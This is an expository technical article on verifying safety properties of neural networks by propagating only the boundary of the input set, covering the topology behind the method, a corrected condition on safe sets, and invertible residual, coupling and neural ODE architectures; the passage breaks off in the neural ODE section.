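# Verifying the safety of invertible neural networks by checking only the boundary of the input set

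## The verification problem and the terms it needs

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a trained network will do on a whole region of inputs. The program that attempts the proof, called a verifier, has to cover infinitely many inputs at once, whereas testing runs the network on one input at a time. Most of the statements people want to prove are safety properties, which require the output to stay within certain limits for every input in a certain set. A standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One of its requirements, quoted by Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, is that the network's score for the advice "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1500 if the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

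Verifiers usually propagate the whole input set through the network, layer by layer, and check where the outputs can end up. The set-boundary method propagates only the set's boundary. This is enough for many safety properties if the network is invertible and its inverse is continuous, because such a network maps the boundary of the input set to the boundary of the output set and the interior to the interior.

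### One network, one question

The problem has three ingredients: a network $N$, which turns $n$ input numbers into $m$ output numbers; an input set $X$, which is compact (closed and bounded) and in practice nearly always a box; and a safe set $S$ of acceptable outputs. The task is to prove

$$N(x) \in S \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

Write $N(X)$ for the reachable set, meaning all the outputs that $N$ produces from $X$. Then the task is to prove $N(X) \subseteq S$.

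A very small network will do to make this concrete. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, drew its weights at random, and Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*, took it over as their first example. It has two inputs, five hidden neurons and two outputs, and it computes $N(x) = W_2 \tanh(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$. Neuron by neuron, these are the weights on the two inputs (a row of $W_1$), the bias (an entry of $b_1$) and the weights with which the neuron's value enters the two outputs (a column of $W_2$):

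| Hidden neuron | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Bias | Weight in output 1 | Weight in output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9507 | −0.7680 | 1.1836 | 0.8280 | 1.4436 |
| 2 | 0.9707 | 0.0270 | −0.9087 | 0.6839 | 0.0824 |
| 3 | −0.6876 | −0.0626 | −0.3463 | 1.0645 | 0.8721 |
| 4 | 0.4301 | 0.1724 | 0.2626 | −0.0302 | 0.1490 |
| 5 | 0.7408 | −0.7948 | −0.6768 | 1.7372 | −1.9154 |

The output biases in $b_2$ are −1.4048 and −0.4827.

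The input set is the unit square $X = [0,1]^2$. The safe set of Liang and colleagues is the rectangle $S = [-3.85, -1.85] \times [-0.9, 1.7]$. (They also require $S$ to be simply connected, which means that any closed loop inside it can shrink to a point without leaving it. Boxes, ellipsoids and convex polytopes all qualify, and the condition only matters once the inside of $X$ goes unchecked.)

Here is what the network does at the four corners of the square and at the middle of one edge:

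| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (−2.60, 1.53) |
| (1, 0) | (−1.91, −0.86) |
| (1, 1) | (−3.70, −0.58) |
| (0, 1) | (−3.55, 1.47) |
| (0, 0.5) | (−3.11, 1.67) |

All five outputs lie in $S$. But the last one comes within 0.03 of the upper limit of 1.7, closer than the output of any corner, and the table does not rule out an input elsewhere whose output exceeds that limit. More samples would increase confidence but never prove that the property holds. Xiang and colleagues tested a network that predicts the position of a robot arm on 5,000 random inputs. All the outputs were safe, but they could prove safety only after computing a sufficiently tight enclosure of all possible outputs. A single input in $X$ whose output falls outside $S$, however, is a counterexample that proves the property false.

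### Why verifiers settle for an enclosure

Verifying safety by computing $N(X)$ exactly is hard even for simple networks. For ReLU networks, whose activation function replaces negative numbers with zero, the verification problem is NP-complete, so every known algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that the problem stays NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output.

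For tanh networks like the one above, we don't even know whether an exact algorithm exists. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) showed that deciding such verification questions in general, for networks with sigmoid, tanh and similar activations, is equivalent to a problem of Alfred Tarski's about the real numbers with the exponential function, which has been open since the 1950s. This is a worst-case result, and a particular network may be easier to verify. If the reachable set lies strictly inside $S$ with some margin, approximate methods will eventually confirm this. The cases where every algorithm might fail are those in which the outputs just touch the boundary of $S$.

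In practice, a verifier computes an over-approximation, a set $\Omega$ that is guaranteed to contain $N(X)$ and has a simpler shape. If $\Omega \subseteq S$, then $N(X) \subseteq S$ however crude the over-approximation is, so the verifier has proved safety and can return "Safe".

If $\Omega$ extends outside $S$, the verifier has to return "Unknown", because the part outside may contain real outputs of the network or only points that the enclosure added. "Unknown" is therefore not a weak form of "unsafe". The rules of the field's annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), give a tool 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and a 150-point penalty for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has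 to produce the input that causes it. The basic set-boundary algorithm of Liang and colleagues returns only "Safe" or "Unknown", so it never refutes a safety property by itself.

### Boxes and zonotopes

The cheapest enclosure is a box, with one interval for each coordinate. To push a box through a layer, one works out the smallest and largest value that each neuron can take, given the intervals of the neurons before it. On the unit square the first hidden neuron of the example ranges over $[-0.535, 1.184]$ before the tanh and over $[-0.489, 0.829]$ after it. Doing the same for the other four neurons and then for the output layer gives

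$$\Omega = [-4.74, -0.91] \times [-2.03, 2.26].$$

This sticks out of $S$ on all four sides, so the answer is "Unknown".

The first hidden neuron takes its smallest value at the input (1, 1) and the second at (0, 0). The bound of −4.74 is loose because it combines both minima, as though $x_1$ could equal 1 and 0 at the same time. A box records the range of each neuron but not the fact that all the neurons depend on the same inputs. Lemesle and colleagues give a short example in which $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$ and interval arithmetic puts $x - x$ in $[-2, 2]$, although it is always 0.

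Zonotopes remember more. A zonotope is a centrally symmetric polytope, which one writes as a centre $c$ plus a weighted sum of generator vectors $g_j$:

$$\{\, c + \varepsilon_1 g_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_k g_k \;:\; -1 \le \varepsilon_j \le 1 \,\}.$$

Different neurons can share the coefficients $\varepsilon_j$. For the unit square, $x_1 = 0.5 + 0.5\varepsilon_1$ and $x_2 = 0.5 + 0.5\varepsilon_2$. Before the tanh, hidden neuron 1 equals $0.324 - 0.475\varepsilon_1 - 0.384\varepsilon_2$ and hidden neuron 5 equals $-0.704 + 0.370\varepsilon_1 - 0.397\varepsilon_2$. Most of the $\varepsilon_1$ part cancels in their sum, which ranges from −1.27 to 0.51. Adding the two neurons' separate intervals gives −2.01 to 1.25, which is nearly twice as wide.

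Zonotopes pass through the linear part of a layer without any error. The tanh is nonlinear, so the verifier encloses its curve in a band around a straight line and adds the width of the band as a new generator. This introduces some approximation error at every neuron.

### The wrapping effect and the price of splitting

Slack accumulates when a set is enclosed again after every step. In Ramon Moore's classic example, a square rotates about a point without changing size. If we replace the tilted square after each small turn with the smallest upright box around it, and turn that box next, the boxes grow without end, because each must contain the rotated corners of the one before. A turn by the angle $\theta$ multiplies the width by $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$, as *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) works out. This growth is called the wrapping effect. *POLAR-Express* (2023) describes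 the same effect for any sequence of linear maps with a box drawn around each result, which is roughly what interval arithmetic does to a deep network. A zonotope can rotate without loss, so it avoids this source of slack, but the slack from the bands around the activation functions still accumulates from layer to layer.

The effect gets worse as the input set gets larger, so the usual remedy is to split $X$ into small cells, enclose the outputs of each cell separately and take the union. Xiang and colleagues tried this on the example network with a longer, thinner input set and a different safe set. The result was "uncertain" with 15 cells and "safe" with 60. Only the number of cells changed, so the first result was uncertain because the computation was too coarse.

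The number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. A cube of side 1 in $n$ dimensions needs $\lceil 1/(2\delta) \rceil^n$ cells of radius $\delta$. At a radius of 0.1, that is 25 cells for two inputs and $5^{12}$, about 244 million, for twelve. A principled reason to leave out part of $X$ is therefore useful, and the set-boundary method is designed to leave out nearly all of it.

### Edges, stretched sheets and folded sheets

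A point is interior to a set if some ball around it lies entirely in the set. The boundary of a closed set consists of the points in the set that are not interior. In the unit square, the point (0.5, 0.5) is interior, and the boundary consists of the four edges. The boundary of an $n$-dimensional box consists of $2n$ flat pieces called facets, each of dimension $n-1$.

Now think of the input set as a rubber sheet and of the network as something that moves each point of the sheet to a new place. If it stretches and bends the sheet within the plane, without tearing it and without laying one part over another, the map is a homeomorphism: it is continuous and one-to-one, and its inverse is continuous as well. The old edge is then the new edge. The example network does this to the unit square, according to Liang and colleagues. Going by where the four corners land, it turns the square over like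 a page and stretches it to roughly three times its area. (The box $\Omega$ above has an area of about 16, so most of it is empty.)

Folding the sheet down the middle is different because the crease, which ran through the interior, becomes one side of the smaller shape. Only the two endpoints of that side come from the sheet's original edge, so someone who followed the edge alone would miss the rest of it. ReLU networks can fold in this way, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

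An open map sends every open set to an open set, so it sends the interior points of a set to interior points of its image. The fold is not open, because it turns a small disc around a point on the crease into a half-disc with that point on its rim. Projecting a solid cube straight down onto the floor, as a shadow, is an open map. It is not a homeomorphism, because many points of the cube land on the same point of the shadow, but the outline of the shadow still comes only from the cube's surface. Some surface points, such as the middle of the top face, land inside the shadow instead of on its outline. This is harmless for a safety check, which only ends up following some points it could have skipped.

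### From differential equations to neural networks

The method comes from control theory, where it was developed for systems whose state evolves by a differential equation. The reachable set of such a system contains the states it can be in at a later time. In *Under-approximating backward reachable sets by polytopes*, Xue, She and Easwaran (2016) used boundary analysis to find starting states that certainly lead into a target region. In *Reach-avoid verification for nonlinear systems based on boundary analysis*, a short note in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, Xue, Easwaran and colleagues (2017) then used it to verify that a system reaches a target while avoiding unsafe states. They propagated only the boundary of the set of initial states. This works because, under a mild smoothness condition on the equation, two solutions that start apart never meet, so the map from initial state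 to later state is a homeomorphism. The 2017 note adds that a boundary can be made up of many simple pieces, so tools that only handle boxes or zonotopes can deal with sets of much more complicated shape.

Systems with delays, whose rate of change depends on an earlier state as well as the present one, need not have this property. *Safe Over- and Under-Approximation of Reachable Sets for Delay Differential Equations* (Xue, Mosaad and colleagues, 2017) shows that they do have it when the delay is short enough. The paper derives an upper limit on the delay below which the Jacobian of the solution map (its matrix of partial derivatives) has a nonzero determinant, and then applies the same boundary computation.

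In 2022, Liang, Ren, Xue and three co-authors extended the approach to neural networks, in what they believed was the first use of the homeomorphism property for this purpose. A neural ODE is a differential equation with a learned right-hand side, so the older argument applies to it directly. Invertible residual networks, which have an inverse by construction, were the other natural candidates. Their paper ended by proposing open maps as a weaker condition to try next. The extended version, *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2023), worked this out for networks whose layers never get wider.

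## Why checking the boundary can be enough

The set-boundary method encloses $N(\partial X)$, the outputs from the boundary $\partial X$ of the input set, and returns "Safe" if the enclosure lies in the safe set $S$. This proves safety only if every interior input must have a safe output whenever all the boundary inputs do. Liang and colleagues justify this in one line by citing a lemma from the earlier work on differential equations, and they reuse that line for open maps in their extended version. A direct three-step derivation from a classical theorem of topology covers both cases and yields a different condition on the safe set from the one in the two papers.

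We assume throughout that $N$ is continuous and $X$ is compact. For the first step, we also assume that $N$ has as many outputs as inputs and is one-to-one on $X$.

### Interior inputs give interior outputs

In one dimension, a continuous one-to-one function on an interval either rises all the way or falls all the way, so its largest and smallest values occur at the two ends.

Brouwer's invariance of domain theorem extends this to any number of dimensions. According to *Domain invariance* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, if $U$ is an open subset of $\mathbb{R}^n$ and $f: U \to \mathbb{R}^n$ is continuous and one-to-one, then $f(U)$ is open and $f$ is a homeomorphism from $U$ to $f(U)$. For a differentiable network whose Jacobian is invertible everywhere, the inverse function theorem is enough to show that $f(U)$ is open. Brouwer's theorem doesn't require $f$ to be differentiable, so it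 also covers networks whose activation functions have kinks.

Take $U$ to be the interior of $X$. If $x$ is an interior point of $X$, then by the theorem some ball around $N(x)$ consists entirely of outputs, which makes $N(x)$ an interior point of $N(X)$. Now take a boundary point $y$ of $N(X)$. The set $N(X)$ is compact and therefore contains its boundary, so $y = N(x)$ for some $x$ in $X$. This $x$ cannot be an interior point, so it lies on the boundary of $X$. In symbols,

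$$\partial N(X) \subseteq N(\partial X).$$

For a one-to-one network the reverse inclusion holds as well, by the same theorem applied to the inverse. Safety only needs the inclusion above.

This argument relies on the input and output spaces having the same dimension. Suppose a map bends the interval $[0,1]$ into a semicircle in the plane. The map is one-to-one and its inverse is continuous, but a curve has no interior in the plane, so every point of the semicircle is a boundary point. The boundary of $[0,1]$, which is just the points 0 and 1, maps only to the semicircle's two ends.

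A related problem arises when one of the inputs is fixed. With three inputs, one of them constant, the input set is a flat square in three-dimensional space. Every point of the square is then a boundary point, so the method has to propagate the whole square. Propagating only the four sides could miss a safety violation, because an invertible network can push the square up into a dome. If the rim stays at height 0 and the middle rises to height 1, the rim satisfies a height limit of 0.5 but the middle violates it.

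### No connected region is partly reached

The second step is the key lemma that if a connected set $C$ in the output space contains no point of $N(\partial X)$, then $N(X)$ contains either all of $C$ or none of it.

Anyone walking from land to sea has to cross the shore. So if a region contains no shore, and one can walk between any two points in it without leaving it, the region is all land or all sea. For the proof, let $R$ be the part of $C$ in $N(X)$.

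- $R$ is closed in $C$, meaning that it contains every limit of its points that lies in $C$. This is because $N(X)$ is compact and contains all limits of its own points.
- $R$ is also open in $C$, meaning that around each of its points there is a small ball whose overlap with $C$ lies in $R$. Take a point $y = N(x)$ of $R$. The input $x$ cannot be on the boundary of $X$, since $C$ contains no outputs of boundary inputs. So $x$ is interior, and by the first step a whole ball around $y$ consists of outputs.

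By definition, a connected set has no subset that is both open and closed in it, except the empty set and the set itself. So $R$ is either empty or all of $C$.

*Inner Approximation of the Range of Vector-Valued Functions* (Goldsztejn and Jaulin, 2010) proves a version of this lemma for boxes. The function must be continuously differentiable and have equally many inputs and outputs, but it need not be one-to-one, so the lemma treats singular points, where the determinant of the Jacobian is zero, in the same way as boundary points. If a box in the output space contains no output of a boundary point or singular point, then it either consists entirely of outputs or contains none. The proof is by contradiction. If the box contained both an output and a non-output, a path between them inside the box would cross the boundary of the set of outputs, which the assumptions rule out. The paper uses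 the lemma to prove that every point in a box is an output, whereas a safety proof uses the case in which the box contains no outputs.

### The soundness theorem

The complement of $S$, meaning everything outside the safe set, falls into one or more connected pieces. The theorem is:

> If $N(\partial X) \subseteq S$ and every connected piece of the complement of $S$ is unbounded, then $N(X) \subseteq S$.

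To derive it, take any piece $C$ of the complement. The outputs of boundary inputs all lie in $S$, so none are in $C$. By the lemma, $N(X)$ then contains either all of $C$ or none of it. But $N(X)$ is bounded and $C$ is not, so $N(X)$ contains none of $C$. This applies to every piece, so no output is unsafe.

In practice, the verifier checks that an over-approximation of $N(\partial X)$ lies in $S$, and the theorem then applies. If a boundary input has an unsafe output, the property is false, because boundary inputs belong to $X$. Checking only the boundary would therefore give the right answer in both cases if $N(\partial X)$ were computed exactly. Any "Unknown" result arises because the over-approximation also includes points outside $N(\partial X)$.

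The input set $X$ can have any shape as long as it is compact. *Reach-Avoid Verification for Nonlinear Systems Based on Boundary Analysis* likewise assumes only that the set of initial states is compact. If $X$ has a hole, its boundary includes the wall of the hole, which the verifier must also propagate.

### Openness does the work

The argument uses Brouwer's theorem only to show that interior inputs have interior outputs. The lemma and the soundness theorem do not otherwise require different inputs to have different outputs, so they hold for any continuous open map, even one with fewer outputs than inputs. Some networks whose layers never widen are continuous open maps. An open map here must send open sets to sets that are open in the full output space. The map from the interval to the semicircle does not qualify, because it sends open sets to sets that are open only within the semicircle.

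The following map is open but not one-to-one. Let $X$ be three quarters of a flat ring with inner radius 1 and outer radius 2, covering the angles from 0° to 270°. Let the map double each point's angle and keep its distance from the centre the same. The image wraps around one and a half times, so it covers the whole ring, and half of the ring twice. The boundary of the whole ring consists of two circles, which are the images of the curved edges of $X$. The images of the two straight edges lie at 0° and 180° and cross the ring from the inner circle to the outer one.

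Godard, Jaulin and Massé (2025), in *Boundary Approach to Characterize the Inner and Outer Approximation of the Image*, call such lines "fake boundaries". If a map from a disk to the plane is continuously differentiable and has no singular points, the boundary of the image always comes from the circle around the disk, even if the image overlaps itself. Fake boundaries make it harder to describe the image from the inside, which is the problem the paper addresses, but they do no harm in a safety check.

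The theorem does not require openness, because the lemma holds whenever $\partial N(X) \subseteq N(\partial X)$. For example, a function on an interval that rises, dips slightly in the middle and rises again is not open, but its extreme values can still be at the two ends. This is hard to know beforehand, since the values at the ends don't show how far the function dips. If it dips below its value at the left end, the boundary check gives a wrong answer.

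### Convex safe sets and the maximum principle

All convex sets, including boxes, ellipsoids and half-spaces, meet the condition on $S$. If $p$ is a point outside a convex set and $q$ is a point in it, the ray from $p$ directly away from $q$ never meets the set. If it did, at a point $r$, then $p$ would lie between $q$ and $r$ and so would be in the set by convexity. The piece of the complement containing $p$ therefore contains the whole ray, so it is unbounded.

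For these sets there is a shorter derivation, which doesn't mention connectedness at all. A closed convex set is an intersection of half-spaces, each of the form $c \cdot y \le d$ for some nonzero vector $c$. So the question is how large the linear function $c \cdot N(x)$ can get. Suppose it takes its largest value over $X$ at an interior point $x$. By openness, a small ball around $N(x)$ consists of outputs. Move from $N(x)$ a short way in the direction of $c$, staying in the ball. This gives another output with a larger value of $c \cdot y$, which contradicts the choice of $x$. Hence

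$$\max_{x \in X} \; c \cdot N(x) \;=\; \max_{x \in \partial X} \; c \cdot N(x),$$

and the same is true of the minimum. This is a maximum principle: every linear function of the output takes its extreme values over $X$ on the boundary of $X$. It applies to a single output and also to the difference between two outputs, which is what matters if the outputs are scores and one of them must stay ahead of another. For a polytope with $k$ faces, $k$ such maxima settle the whole safety question.

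The principle extends to any convex function of the output, such as the distance from a reference point. To see this, let $S$ be the set of points where the function is at most its maximum over $N(\partial X)$. $S$ is convex and contains $N(\partial X)$, so by the soundness theorem it contains $N(X)$.

The second output of the small tanh network from the first section must not exceed 1.7 on the unit square. Numerical evaluation along the four edges gives a maximum of about 1.669, near the input (0, 0.45). Since the network is a homeomorphism on the square, no interior input can give a larger value than the edges do. A verifier still has to enclose the edges' outputs rigorously, because numerical evaluation doesn't prove the bound. But it can search four line segments instead of the whole square.

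### "Simply connected" is the wrong condition

Liang and colleagues' paper on neural networks and its extended version instead require a simply connected safe set, in which every loop can shrink to a point. This condition is too weak in three dimensions.

Let $S$ be the shell of all points whose distance from the origin is between 1 and 2. It is simply connected, because a loop around the hollow in the middle can slide off to one side and then shrink to a point. Let $X$ be the ball of radius 1.5 around the origin, and let $N$ be the identity map, which is a homeomorphism. The boundary of $X$ is the sphere of radius 1.5, which lies entirely in $S$, so the algorithm would return "Safe". But the centre of the ball and every other point less than 1 from the origin have unsafe outputs.

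In the plane, the published condition works for a box-shaped input set and a homeomorphism. The boundary of the box is a loop, and so is its image. If that image can shrink to a point inside $S$, it passes over every point it encloses, so all those points lie in $S$. In three dimensions, the boundary of the input set is a surface, and even if every loop in $S$ can shrink to a point inside $S$, a surface may not be able to. The sphere of radius 1.5 can't shrink to a point inside the shell, because it would have to pass through the hollow.

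Simple connectedness is also a stronger condition than necessary in some cases. A solid doughnut is not simply connected, because a loop around the ring can't shrink to a point without leaving the doughnut. But its complement is a single unbounded piece, so the boundary check is still valid.

| Safe set | Simply connected? | Is every piece of the complement unbounded? | Is the boundary check valid? |
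|---|---|---|---|
| Box or other convex set | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flat ring in the plane | No | No | No |
| Shell in three dimensions | Yes | No | No |
| Solid ring in three dimensions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two separate boxes, in two or more dimensions | No | Yes | Yes |

If $S$ is closed, the condition on its complement is also necessary for the check to be valid for every compact input set and every homeomorphism. Suppose the complement of $S$ has a bounded piece. Let $X$ be that piece together with its boundary, and let $N$ be the identity again. The boundary of $X$ lies in $S$, so the check passes, although the whole piece is unsafe.

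The error is in the wording and doesn't affect the published experiments, because all their safe sets are boxes. (The safe set for a cart-and-pole model with twelve state variables restricts only two of them, but it is still convex.) The error would matter to someone who relied on the condition as written and used the method with a hollow safe set in three or more dimensions.

The control-theory papers use the phrase for a different set. In their work on systems with delays, Xue and colleagues require the set of initial states to be simply connected and compact. In *Under-Approximating Backward Reachable Sets by Semialgebraic Sets*, Xue, She and Easwaran require the same of the target region, whose boundary they propagate backwards in time. The condition may have moved from there to the safe set when the method was applied to neural networks, but this is a guess.

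Isabelle's *invariance of domain* (2016), a machine-checked addition to the library of the proof assistant Isabelle, gives another correct condition. Let $A$ be a bounded set whose boundary lies in a set $T$. If there is a continuous map, defined on $A$ and its boundary, that sends $A$ into $T$ and leaves every point of $T$ where it is, then $A$ lies in $T$. With $A = N(X)$ and $T = S$, this gives a second proof of soundness for closed convex safe sets, because the map that sends each point to the nearest point of $S$ is continuous and leaves the points of $S$ where they are. For the shell, no such map exists on the ball of radius 1.5, because points near the centre would have to move outwards in all directions, which would break continuity.

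The same correction applies inside a network. Liang et al. point out that a verifier can propagate only the boundary through a middle section of a network and then continue with the remaining layers. It must first cover the enclosure of the boundary outputs with a filled-in set, because the outputs of interior inputs go through the remaining layers too. Liang et al. ask for this set to be simply connected and mention polytopes, zonotopes and intervals, which are safe choices because they are convex. Simple connectedness alone is not enough, since a hollow shell around the boundary outputs can be simply connected and still leave out the interior.

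### A forbidden region in the middle

Some safety properties have a bounded unsafe region. For example, if the outputs are positions that must avoid a bounded obstacle $O$, the safe set is everything outside $O$, and the unsafe region is $O$. The soundness theorem therefore does not apply, and the boundary check alone can pass even when some outputs are unsafe.

In the tanh network, for example, the centre of the unit square, (0.5, 0.5), maps to about (−3.14, 0.64). A round obstacle of radius 0.1 centred at that output would contain it, even though the outputs of all four edges stay well clear of the obstacle.

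The key lemma implies that if the obstacle $O$ is connected and contains no output of a boundary input, then $N(X)$ contains all of $O$ or none of it. It is therefore enough to pick one point $p$ in $O$ and check whether it is the output of an input in $X$. If the network's inverse can be computed on the whole output space, one can compute $N^{-1}(p)$ and check whether it lies in $X$. If it does not, no input in $X$ reaches the obstacle. If it does, $N^{-1}(p)$ is an input that hits the obstacle, so this test can disprove safety as well as prove it. An obstacle with several separate parts requires checking one point from each part. This argument is derived from the lemma and does not appear in the papers by Liang and colleagues.

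Computers usually find the inverse only approximately. To confirm a hit, one can run the network forwards on the input found and check that the output is in $O$, which works best if $p$ is well inside the obstacle. To confirm a miss, one needs a bound on the inverse's error to be certain that the true $N^{-1}(p)$ lies outside $X$.

A network known to be one-to-one only on $X$, like the tanh example, may have no inverse to compute. The lemma also gives a safety check that doesn't need an inverse. The check searches for a path that starts in the obstacle, avoids the enclosure of the boundary outputs and ends at a point known not to be an output. Interval arithmetic can quickly compute a crude box around $N(X)$, and any point outside that box can serve as the endpoint. If the search finds such a path, the obstacle and the path together form a connected set that contains no boundary outputs and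 at least one point that is not an output. By the lemma, no point in the set is an output, so the obstacle is safe. The search must fail for the round obstacle above, because the images of the four edges surround it.

### Uncertain parameters

A model may also depend on a constant parameter that is known only within limits, such as a mass in a differential equation. *Reach-Avoid Verification for Nonlinear Systems Based on Boundary Analysis* already allows for such parameters. Let $N_p(x)$ be the output when the parameter is $p$, and let $P$ be the set of possible values.

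The soundness theorem applies to one value of $p$ at a time. If $N_p$ is continuous and open on the interior of $X$, and $N_p(\partial X) \subseteq S$, then $N_p(X) \subseteq S$. To cover every $p \in P$, the verifier must propagate the boundary of $X$ together with all of $P$, including its interior.

A one-dimensional example shows why the boundary check must cover every parameter value, not just the extremes. Let $N_p(x) = x + 1 - p^2$, with $x$ in $[0,1]$ and $p$ in $[-1,1]$, and let the safe set be $[0,1]$. For each fixed $p$, the map is a shift, so it is one-to-one. At $p = -1$ and $p = 1$ the shift is zero, so every output is safe. At $p = 0$ the outputs fill $[1,2]$, and all but one of them are unsafe. Checking only the endpoints of both intervals would miss these unsafe outputs, but checking $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ for all $p$ would find the unsafe output 2 at $x = 1$ and $p = 0$.

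With $n$ inputs and $k$ uncertain parameters, the set to propagate has dimension $n - 1 + k$ instead of $n + k$. This still removes one dimension, but that is a smaller share of the work when there are many parameters.

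## Networks that are invertible by design

The soundness theorem needs a network that is continuous and one-to-one on the input set, which is not obvious from the weights of an ordinary trained network. The simplest solution is to build the network from invertible layers. If every layer is a homeomorphism from $\mathbb{R}^n$ onto itself, so is the whole network, and the boundary check is valid for every compact input set without further tests.

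Invertible residual networks, coupling networks and neural ODEs are all invertible in theory, but a computer evaluates a slightly different map. For neural ODEs, the difference can be large enough to make the boundary check give a wrong answer.

### Residual blocks

A residual network, or ResNet, is a chain of blocks, each of which adds a correction to its own input:

$$F(x) = x + g(x).$$

Here $g$ is a small neural network with as many outputs as inputs. Its Lipschitz constant $L = \mathrm{Lip}(g)$ is the smallest number for which $|g(x) - g(x')| \le L\,|x - x'|$ for all $x$ and $x'$. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018) proved in *Invertible Residual Networks* that $F$ is invertible if $L < 1$.

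The reason is that the correction is too weak to cancel the difference between two inputs. If the inputs are a distance $d$ apart, their corrections differ by at most $Ld$, so by the triangle inequality

$$(1-L)\,|x-x'| \;\le\; |F(x)-F(x')| \;\le\; (1+L)\,|x-x'|.$$

The left-hand side is positive for $x \ne x'$, so $F$ is one-to-one. The inequality also implies that the inverse is continuous, with a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/(1-L)$.

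It remains to show that every $y$ is an output. We need an $x$ with $x + g(x) = y$, or $x = y - g(x)$. Start with $x_0 = y$ and repeat

$$x_{k+1} = y - g(x_k).$$

Each step is at most $L$ times as long as the one before, so the total length of the steps after $x_k$ is at most $\frac{L^k}{1-L}|x_1 - x_0|$. The sequence therefore converges, and since $g$ is continuous, the limit solves the equation. This is Banach's fixed-point theorem applied to the map $x \mapsto y - g(x)$.

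A one-dimensional example is $F(x) = x - 0.5\tanh x$, with $L = 0.5$. To find the input whose output is 1, the iteration starts at 1 and gives 1.3808, 1.4406, 1.4469, 1.4475 and 1.4476. By the formula, the error after these five steps is at most 0.024, and the actual error is below 0.0001. The inputs 0 and 1 have outputs 0 and 0.619, which are 0.619 apart, within the inequality's limits of 0.5 and 1.5.

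With $L = 2$, the block $x - 2\tanh x$ is not invertible, because it maps 0, 1.915 and −1.915 all to 0 (to three decimals).

The two-sided inequality also gives the error bound needed in the test for a bounded obstacle. If $\hat{x}$ is an approximate inverse of the point $p$, the true inverse lies within $|F(\hat{x}) - p|/(1-L)$ of $\hat{x}$. For a chain of blocks, the factors $1-L$ multiply. Ten blocks with $L = 0.9$ give a factor of $10^{-10}$, so the bound on the error in the inverse is ten billion times the error in the output. The test therefore works best with few blocks or small Lipschitz constants.

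The condition $L < 1$ is sufficient but not necessary. With $g(x) = 5x$ the block is multiplication by 6, which is plainly invertible.

### Keeping the Lipschitz constant below 1

Weight matrices alternate with activation functions inside $g$. ReLU, tanh and similar activations never increase the distance between two points, so $\mathrm{Lip}(g)$ is at most the product of the matrices' spectral norms. The spectral norm $\|W\|$ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it multiplies the length of any vector.

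Spectral normalisation keeps these norms down during training. The training program estimates the norm of each $W$, and if the estimate $\tilde\sigma$ exceeds a chosen number $c < 1$, it replaces $W$ by $cW/\tilde\sigma$. It computes the estimate by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector $v$ by $W$ and then by $W^\top$, rescaling the result to length 1 each time. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that $W$ stretches most, and $|Wv|$ is the estimate.

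For any $v$ of length 1, $|Wv|$ is at most $\|W\|$, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. Suppose $W$ stretches the first coordinate by 1.2 and leaves the second alone, and the iteration starts at (0.1, 0.995). After one round the estimate is 1.00. If $c = 0.9$, the program uses this estimate to rescale $W$ to a norm of 0.9, but the actual norm is then 1.08. After ten rounds the estimate is 1.19 and the rescaled matrix has a norm of about 0.91, which is safely below 1. But the iteration doesn't show how far the estimate still is from the true norm, so it can't prove that $L < 1$.

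Behrmann and colleagues were aware of this, and after training they computed the norms of the convolutional layers directly, using a singular value decomposition of the Fourier-transformed filters. All the norms in their normalised networks were below 1 and close to $c$. In the same kind of network without normalisation, about two thirds of the layers had norms above 1.

A proof must also account for rounding in this last computation. An easy alternative is to multiply the largest row sum of absolute values in $W$ by the largest column sum of absolute values and take the square root. The result is never smaller than the spectral norm, but it can be much larger.

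### Coupling blocks

Coupling blocks don't need any limit on Lipschitz constants. They split the input into two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and compute

$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1).$$

To invert the block, undo the additions in reverse order:

$$x_2 = y_2 - G(y_1), \qquad x_1 = y_1 - F(x_2).$$

The inverse evaluates $F$ and $G$ only in the forward direction, so they can be any continuous functions, including ones that are not invertible. For example, with $F(u) = u^2$ and $G(u) = 3|u|$, the input (1, 2) gives $y_1 = 1 + 4 = 5$ and $y_2 = 2 + 15 = 17$. The inverse recovers the second input as $17 - 15 = 2$ and then the first as $5 - 4 = 1$.

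RevNet, which Aidan Gomez and three co-authors introduced in 2017, used such blocks to save memory. Training normally stores every layer's values, but in an invertible network they can be recomputed from the output. The image classifier i-RevNet (2018) also used invertible steps to reduce an image's resolution between blocks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Behrmann and colleagues measured an error of 5.6% for an i-RevNet and 5.5% for an ordinary residual network of comparable size.

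These blocks preserve volume because each of the two additions shifts some coordinates by an amount that depends only on the others. So if the safe set has a smaller volume than the input set, we can conclude without running the network that some output is unsafe.

A common variant, the affine coupling block, also multiplies one part by a scale factor that depends on the other. It is invertible as long as the factor is never zero, because the inverse divides by it. The block can change volumes, but it is much more vulnerable to rounding errors.

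### Neural ODEs

A neural ODE sends an input $x$ to the state $z(T)$ of the differential equation

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(z, t), \qquad z(0) = x,$$

where $f$ is a neural network. Suppose $f$ is continuous in $t$ and its Lipschitz constant in $z$ is at most $C$ at all times. Networks with ReLU or tanh activations satisfy this. A standard theorem then says that exactly one solution passes through each point at each time, and that one can follow it as far as one likes both forwards and backwards.

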